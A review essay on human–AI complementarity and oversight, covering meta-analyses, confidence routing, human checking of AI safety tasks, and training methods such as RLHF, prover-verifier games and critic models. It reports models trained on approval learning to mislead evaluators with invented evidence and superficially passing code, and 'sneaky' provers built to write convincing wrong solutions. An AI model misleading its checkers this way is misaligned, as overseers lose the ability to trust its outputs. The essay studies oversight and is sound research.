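A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they are more accurate together than either is alone. This is a stricter test than whether the AI helps the person. In *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* (2023), 20 emergency physicians estimated the probability that patients had bacteria in their blood. With an AI's predictions, their area under the curve, which measures how well estimates separate patients who have a condition from those who don't (0.5 is guessing), rose from 0.639 to 0.703. The AI alone scored 0.770, so its predictions helped the physicians, but the combination was not complementary.

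A person who accepted every answer would be exactly as accurate as the AI. To do better, the person has to correct more of its mistakes than they introduce:

accuracy together = p + (1 − p) × a − p × b

Here a is the chance that the person corrects a wrong answer, and b is the chance that they replace a right answer with a wrong one. An AI that is right 90% of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the person improves accuracy only if a is more than nine times b.

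Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Across 370 comparisons, people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). They did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

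The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same across different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
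|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People introduced more mistakes than they corrected with hotel reviews, for a net loss of four points, but they had a net gain of 17 points with birds. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves over the AI. Checking an explanation seems to require skill at the task too, since a person can only judge a reason for calling a bird a finch if they know something about finches.

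Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect in this review, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less effort into studying them. That may go too far, because the overall result can hide gains on right answers that cancel losses on wrong ones, as happened in the study by Bansal and colleagues. It could also hide different effects under different conditions.

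Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for one such condition in the same 74 papers. Only 10 told participants the correct answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, the person and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants had both explanations and feedback, the combination performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the interval included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

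Feedback could plausibly matter because it shows people what the reasons for a wrong answer tend to look like. But the evidence is correlational, because no experiment in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Only 24 of the comparisons had both feedback and explanations. The finding also has limited use in practice, because the correct diagnosis or the outcome of a loan may arrive months later or never.

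The 2024 review mostly covered older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They found much the same result across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself.

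In this update, the AI helped people more when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002), but the researchers report no such link for complementary performance. This is what we would expect if explanations mainly make people accept more answers. When the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its answers brings the person closer to its accuracy but can't take them past it. The researchers treat these associations as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Their checks on the AI agents covered only 30 papers at each stage.

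### Letting AI confidence decide who answers

A person who is less accurate than the AI on average may still be more accurate on the cases it finds difficult. Routing uses this by accepting the AI's answer when its confidence is high and sending the case to a person when it is low. The gain over using the AI alone is

share of cases sent × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)

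Jain and colleagues had people check the 280 sentences that their fact-checking model was least certain about. The model was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. Because these sentences were only 14.6% of the total, using the majority vote for them raised the accuracy of the whole system by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people also saw quotes, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of these sentences, which raised the system's accuracy to 91.3%.

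Some of that last gain probably comes from practice. When the same pool of raters worked without help in a later round, routing reached 90.3%. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold based on its results, which makes the first figure slightly too high, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

Routing has also worked with physicians. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023), an AI read chest X-rays for a severe lung condition and passed the ones it was unsure about to physicians. This did better than either the physicians or the AI alone. The AI was more accurate than the physicians on easy images but less accurate on difficult ones.

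Routing can't correct a mistake that the AI makes with confidence. In the fact-checking data, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and about 111 of those were among the 280 that people saw. Nobody looked at the other 125 or so, more than half of the mistakes.

### Checking AI behaviour for safety

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked whether people still improve accuracy when the task is to oversee AI. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets. CulturalBench and FACTS test factual knowledge, BBEH-Safety tests reasoning, and Diff-Aware covers bias and fairness. In Attune, the checker judges which of two replies in a conversation a person preferred. In SafeAgent, the checker judges whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. In Liar's Bench and SHADE-Arena, the checker looks for deception or sabotage by an AI.

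The researchers recruited 416 people online and had three of them judge each item in each of three conditions. In one condition, people had no help. The other two adapted methods that Xu and colleagues had tested. In Top-N, a Sonnet model from Anthropic listed up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. In iterative subtask delegation, Google's Gemini split up the question, filled in the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

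Without help, the majority vote of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The majority vote was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a router that always picked the right source would have scored 78.0%.

That figure overstates what anyone could achieve. On a yes-or-no question, a person who guesses will be right on half of the AI's mistakes, and no router can identify which half. Still, people added more than a second AI did. On items set aside for testing, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Gemini would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with at least 78.1% for a perfect choice between people and either model.

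Help from the AI removed much of this advantage. The table compares people's accuracy on items the model got right when answering alone with their accuracy on items it got wrong. The figures for the items it got right are calculated from the other figures.

| | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | about 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Top-N from Sonnet | about 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
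| No help, compared with Gemini | about 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtask delegation from Gemini | about 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

If only the person's answer matters, delegation is worthwhile when the model is right more than 56% of the time, and Top-N when it is right more than 69% of the time. But Shi and colleagues wanted the human answers as a check on the model, so the results when the model was wrong matter most. People with help corrected only about a fifth of the model's mistakes. Their accuracy at recognising dangerous plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with delegation.

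Showing people several candidate answers did not make them compare the answers. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. In delegation, the AI often left people little to do, and on the cultural questions it had already filled in 96% of the parts.

Routing did not make up for this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they chose the router that scored best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. One reason is that the models' confidence only moderately predicted their mistakes. Sonnet's stated confidence, for example, had an area under the curve of 0.73.

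These comparisons need some caution. The researchers collected the three conditions in separate studies, and they call the differences observational because their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. The models answering alone could search the web on the two factual datasets, but the assistants never could, which probably explains part of a 26-point drop with Top-N on FACTS. The researchers also kept only datasets on which a model had scored below 70%, to leave room for people to contribute, so the results describe tasks that current models find hard.

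### When the AI is nearly always right

On many other tasks, a model is right 90% or 99% of the time, and a checker has to be very good to improve on it. The table shows the most a checker could add, using the bell-curve model of discrimination and assuming the checker sets the best possible cutoff. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as a correct verdict. In the experiments described so far, d′ ranged from below zero to about 2 and was mostly under 1.

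| AI is right | Checker's d′ | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy with checker | Cut in total cost if accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 4% | 90.1% | 42% |
| 90% | 2 | 46% | 93.0% | 70% |
| 99% | 1 | almost none | 99.0% | 1% |
| 99% | 2 | 10% | 99.05% | 28% |

The third and fourth columns treat all mistakes as equally serious. The last column uses a stricter cutoff, suited to mistakes that are not equally serious, and compares the result with accepting every answer unread. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth keeping people involved even when an AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare and very serious errors.

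The table also shows that a good checker of a very accurate AI should let most of its mistakes through. If the checker has a d′ of 2, and rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, the best cutoff catches 84% of wrong answers when half of the answers are wrong, 46% when a tenth are, and 10% when a hundredth are. The checker is equally skilled and diligent in all three cases, but rejecting more answers would throw out more right ones than wrong ones.

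Real people are likely to do worse than this. Shi and colleagues cite automation research in which operators monitored a system least well when their workload was heavy and when they trusted it most. A check that almost never finds anything is also rarely worth the effort, according to the effort rule that Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed. A checker who sees one mistake in a hundred answers has few chances to learn what the AI's mistakes look like, even with perfect feedback. Laboratory experiments, in which up to half of the answers are wrong, probably make people look more alert than they would be at work.

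The mistakes that remain can also be the ones people find hardest. In the safety study, the unaided groups were right on about 76% of the items Sonnet got right and 37% of those it got wrong. These rates would have been about equal if people's errors were unrelated to Sonnet's. As models improve, the easy mistakes will probably disappear first, and unaided people may be able to correct an even smaller share of those left.

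Sending people only doubtful cases helps them stay vigilant, because it gives them more errors to find. In the fact-checking data, the AI had got about 40% of the sentences sent to people wrong, compared with 8% of the rest. But this leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked, and Shi and colleagues say that researchers should test new kinds of help on those. A developer could also send people a random sample of confident answers. A hundred from the fact-checking AI would contain about eight mistakes. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, a hundred would contain about one, and a checker who wrongly rejected 2% of right answers would raise about two false alarms.

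## What training rewards: convincing answers, checkable solutions and useful critiques

A checker can only judge what the model writes, and training shapes how the model writes. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for the same question, each output is scored, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring answers by how much people like them makes the model better at writing answers people like, while scoring them against an answer key makes it better at reaching the right answer, even if its working is hard to follow. A developer can also reward solutions that a weaker checker can judge correctly, or criticisms that point to real flaws.

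### Rewarding approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs far more ratings than people can supply, so the developer usually trains a separate model, called a reward model, to predict them. The main model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The developer wants correct answers, but the training only rewards answers that people are predicted to approve of.

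For easy questions, rewarding answers that convince raters hardly differs from rewarding correct answers. But when raters can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, their ratings depend on other features, such as fluency, length and confidence, and training then increases those.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. In their reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage and argued for its choice. In their programming task, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 reading evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could look at the passage, but it was too long to read in that time, at about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The ten programming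 evaluators, students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they approximated one by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest official tests. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

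| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | All outputs approved, change | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Right outputs approved, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% to 65.1% | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | about −10 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% to 70.2% | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | about +2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | about 0 |

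The paper's abstract gives the increases in false approvals as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. After training, people approved wrong outputs about 60% more often on both tasks, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

The last column is a rough estimate. If training doesn't change the share of correct answers, p, then overall approval changes by p × dH + (1 − p) × dF, and the rate of mistaken verdicts changes by (1 − p) × dF − p × dH. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2p × dH. The figures in the table use a p of about one half for the reading answers and one third for the programs, because those are the shares that were correct.

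Unlike in most of the earlier experiments, nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the change would make people more accurate only if the AI were right about 90% of the time. With the other two rewards, it would not help however often the AI was right. After training on judgements of arguments, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

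Carelessness doesn't explain this. On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the scoring may exaggerate the change. Evaluators could say they were unsure, and Wen and colleagues counted that as disagreeing with the model, so people may only have been undecided about some of the wrong answers counted as rejected before training.

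The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model kept to one side and invented more plausible evidence. On the programming task, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, people rejected the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, and approved the trained model's, which passed 26.8%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

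When the researchers rewarded the reading model for correct answers and the programming model for passing every official test, correctness rose and people approved far fewer wrong outputs than after the other training. However, this did not teach the reading model to explain its answers. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, and people often said they were unsure.

### Whether ordinary training does this

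Wen and colleagues present their result as a side effect of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and disagree in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique presented at ICLR 2026. On the reading task, the software had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. When the critics reran the training, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

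They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passage for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The cut passages therefore explain why the model failed to learn the task, but perhaps not all of the original result.

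One version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply in which the original researchers defend their setup. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that companies without the largest budgets may face the same limits. They withheld the passage from the reward model because human raters with little time can't check a long document for every answer. Both points are reasonable, but the original paper did not mention either restriction. The human evaluators in the original study could also search the passage that the reward model never received.

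Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining wrong answers are more convincing than before. Even if they are, people could still approve fewer wrong answers overall. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers would be wrong, and if people approved 46.7% of those, they would approve about 24. After the corrected training, 28 would be wrong, and at the original study's higher approval rate of 70.2%, people would approve about 20.

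The programming result is harder to dismiss. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

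The original result is best read as a warning about cases where the model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The model can then improve its score only by becoming more persuasive. This could also happen with complete inputs if the questions are too hard for both the model and its raters.

A more recent study, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), used AI raters to compare versions of the same models saved at different stages of training. One stage, preference optimisation, trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For one model, the researchers took the wrong answers to school maths problems that the raters had misjudged when they saw the answer alone. When the raters also saw the model's working, they recognised 71.7% of these answers as wrong for the version saved before preference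 optimisation, but only 60.2% for the version saved after it. The errors became harder to detect even though the model had become much more accurate over its training as a whole.

Part of the drop could arise because a model stops getting the easy questions wrong as it improves, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot in any style of writing. Zhu and colleagues also ran a study with 19 students, who judged 83.6% of answers to competition problems correctly without the working and 80.9% with it. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. The study did not compare models before and after preference training, so it can't confirm that the drop occurs in people.

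### Rewarding only the right answer

If rewarding approval is the problem, a developer might reward only the correct final answer, as much of the training of reasoning models does. The model's solutions can then be accurate but very hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model this way on school maths problems. As training went on, the model began solving each problem several times in one solution, and later its working became largely unintelligible, although its answers were still right.

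Before the model had this training, people with 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. Afterwards they were slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors.

Later studies find a similar pattern with AI readers. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for correctness alone produced the least legible reasoning of the methods compared, 2.1 points below the untrained model according to an AI rater. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave a much weaker model the first part of each trace from 12 reasoning models and had it finish the problem. A trace scored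 highly if the weaker model could use it to reach the right answer.

More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked 11th for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so an accurate model can still write a useful trace. The ranking doesn't directly measure how well a person would catch an error. The weaker models were continuing the work instead of judging it, and the researchers used only problems that all the large models had solved.

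### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make solutions checkable by adding a second model to the training. The prover model writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier model scores how likely each one is to be correct. They hoped that if a weak model can check a solution, a hurried person can too.

Simply rewarding the prover for a high score would repeat the problem with approval, since the prover would learn the verifier's weaknesses. The researchers therefore gave the prover two roles. A prompt tells it to be either "helpful", which means writing a correct and convincing solution, or "sneaky", which means writing a wrong but convincing one. Each round of training has two phases:

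1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. In the first round, the solutions come from the untrained prover. Later rounds add solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.
2. The prover learns to earn a high score in whichever role the prompt assigns. It trains on different problems from the verifier.

Both models start each round from their original state. The verifier gets harder to fool only because its training data now contains the tricks that worked in earlier rounds, so the next sneaky prover has to find new ones.

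The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of other solutions to the same problem in the same role.

| Verifier's score | Helpful, right answer | Helpful, wrong answer | Sneaky, right answer | Sneaky, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | V′ | −V′ | −V′ | V′ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover earns the most for a correct solution that the verifier finds much more convincing than the others. A correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average earns −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one. This puts convincingness ahead of correctness. A version that put the prover's role, helpful or sneaky, first worked worse. In that version, the two kinds of prover soon wrote in recognisably different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier could then tell them apart without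 learning to check the maths.

In one problem, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution correctly calculates that Shawna is nine, but then gives five times nine as 36. A later one calculates Shawna's age as "3 × 5 = 15" and her father's as 75. Its arithmetic is correct, but it multiplies by the wrong number from the question, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the solution with the question.

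To test legibility, the researchers showed solutions to 75 people, later excluding four who did no better than chance. The others made about 16,000 judgements under the 45-second limit. Roughly half of these were on correct solutions, so accepting more solutions regardless of whether they were correct would not have raised accuracy. People became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end they did as well as they had on the original model's solutions, and the new model solved many more problems than the original. The paper shows the accuracy rates only in graphs.

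Training therefore preserved the legibility that correctness-only training would have destroyed, but it did not make solutions more legible than they were at the start. In the main study, the only wrong solutions people saw were the helpful prover's accidental mistakes. An earlier pilot, with ten people and a one-minute limit, included the sneaky solutions, and people became worse at judging them over the rounds. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because everyone saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

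The same pilot included a prover whose reward came only from the verifier's score, with no known answers and no roles. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the verifier learned from the prover's latest mistakes after each round. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but human accuracy did not change significantly.

The size of the verifier also matters. The game worked with verifiers whose initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When the fraction was a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive phrases. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

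### The price in correct answers

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Leike calls this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the game achieved half the accuracy gain of correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model.

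More accurate checking may not make up for that. Suppose people misjudge 15% of the legible model's solutions and 30% of the other model's, and that for each model the error rate is the same for right and wrong solutions.

| Calculated example, 100 problems | Correct verdicts | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for correctness, 80 right | 70 | 56 | 6 |
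| Trained with the game, 60 right | 85 | 51 | 6 |

The checker is right much more often with the legible model, but accepts as many wrong solutions and fewer right ones. Someone who just wants solutions to maths problems would prefer the less legible model. The legible model is better for someone who needs to know which solutions are right, such as a developer collecting verdicts for further training. It would also lead to more right solutions being accepted if people misjudged more than 20% of the legible solutions.

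The game also needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on school maths, where solutions are fairly standardised, and expect it to be less useful in fields where reliable answers are expensive to collect. They hope a model trained on many subjects with known answers would write legibly in others, but they did not test this.

### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

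Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by training two models. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then a translator to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. They call a translator faithful if it keeps the final answer the same, even if the rewritten steps don't describe how the solver reached it.

The game otherwise resembles the original, with a sneaky translator that writes convincing cases for wrong answers. The researchers show it the right answer, so it can avoid that answer without having to solve the problem.

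| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Original kind of game, one model for both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so making solutions checkable barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the original game probably overstates the improvement, though. The model in that game had to write its checkable solution without any scratch work first, which Kim and Lee say may have been another main cause of its low accuracy. They also used small, older models and trained for only two rounds.

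They ran no experiments with people. As evidence of legibility, they report that the translator's text generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing errors in the second round. But shorter, more structured text is not necessarily easier to check, as the summaries of reasoning traces showed.

The translator also has to argue for the solver's answer when that answer is wrong, which was 43% of the time here. The training reward discourages it from being very convincing in those cases, but outside training it has no answer key. Whether it helps a checker depends on whether its rewriting makes errors in the solver's reasoning easier to see or hides them. An experiment could measure this by giving one group the solver's text and another the translator's, and comparing how many wrong answers each group accepts.

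Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting explanations in a different style did not help AI raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Rewriting helped when it added information from outside the original text. For maths, this came from comparing the solution with other attempts at the same problem, which exposed inconsistencies. For factual questions, it came from an external fact-check. This gives some reason to doubt that a translator working from a single solution will help, since it has less to add, though it may notice errors as it rewrites.

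### Rewarding useful critiques

A model can also help a checker by looking for flaws in an answer. A good critique points to a specific line or sentence, so the checker has only one thing to verify. When the model finds nothing, the checker learns much less, since the model may have missed a flaw.

OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) reports that people found about 50% more flaws when they saw the critiques. Some of the summaries were written by people to be deliberately misleading, which makes this a harder test than most. Larger models were better at criticising their own work, and increasing their size improved their critiques more than their summaries.

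The study counted the flaws people found, which is different from measuring how accurately they verify answers. Readers who see more criticisms can also report more flaws in a good summary, and a summary is rarely just right or wrong.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. Other contractors then rated critiques of that code, and the researchers trained a critic model on the ratings. The critic was still trained on human approval, but the raters knew where at least one bug was, so a critique could not earn a good rating just by sounding expert.

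On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to reject false alarms.

A critic that reports more problems will usually find more real bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that generates many critiques and picks one using a quality score plus an adjustable bonus for each problem the critique points out. Raising the bonus produces more thorough critiques with more invented bugs.

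How thorough a critic should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how well the checker can dismiss false alarms. In a hypothetical example, an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. A cautious critic finds the error in 60% of the wrong answers and reports a nonexistent error in 10% of the right ones. A thorough critic finds the error in 80% of the wrong answers but reports a nonexistent error in 30% of the right ones.

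| Invented example | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Correct verdicts | Total cost if accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, accept everything | 0 | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Cautious critic, checker believes it | 60 | 90 | 870 | 490 |
| Thorough critic, checker believes it | 80 | 270 | 710 | 470 |
| Cautious critic, checker dismisses two thirds of invented errors | 60 | 30 | 930 | 430 |
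| Thorough critic, checker dismisses two thirds of invented errors | 80 | 90 | 890 | 290 |

A checker who believes every criticism makes more mistakes than one who accepts every answer unread, so using the critic is justified only if missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct answer. If the checker can dismiss most of the invented errors, the cautious critic improves accuracy, and the thorough one is much better when missed errors do serious harm. The example optimistically assumes that the checker never dismisses a real error, but someone who has just dismissed several false alarms may well dismiss the next criticism even if it is correct.

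This makes it important to measure how people respond to invented errors as well as how many real ones they find. For example, most of the sentences that ReasonDiag flagged in reasoning traces were sound, but its developers did not measure how many right answers people rejected because of the false alarms.

The prover-verifier game could supply better training material for critics. Kirchner and colleagues suggest having the sneaky prover write flawed solutions, as contractors did with code. The flaws would be subtle because the prover had to get them past a verifier, and the trainers would know which solutions were flawed.

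### Comparing the three rewards

Approval training rewards any output that a rater accepts. The prover-verifier game rewards solutions that a weaker checker can correctly judge as right or wrong, and critique training rewards finding flaws. After approval training, the checker still has to find any errors without help. With a legible solution, they have to follow each step, and with a critique, they mostly have to decide whether one specific complaint is correct.

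| Reward | Best human evidence | Human data still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | More wrong outputs approved on reading and programming tasks | A repeat of the human study with full passages and current models |
| Checkability by a small verifier | Faster and more accurate checking of school maths than after correctness-only training | A sound test with deliberately misleading solutions, and any test of a separate translator |
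| Useful critiques | More flaws found in summaries and more bugs found in code | Acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, including when the critic invents a flaw |

Debate is another way to reward criticism. Greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate when an opponent could reply and less accurate when none could, so developers who train models to be persuasive also need to give an opponent an incentive to object.

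None of these studies compared the three rewards on the same problems with the same checkers. Most also used short tasks with known answers, which let researchers score every verdict. Wen and colleagues point out that developers often judge their models by quick human ratings or by reading a few examples themselves. If training has made errors harder to see, both methods will wrongly suggest that the model has improved.
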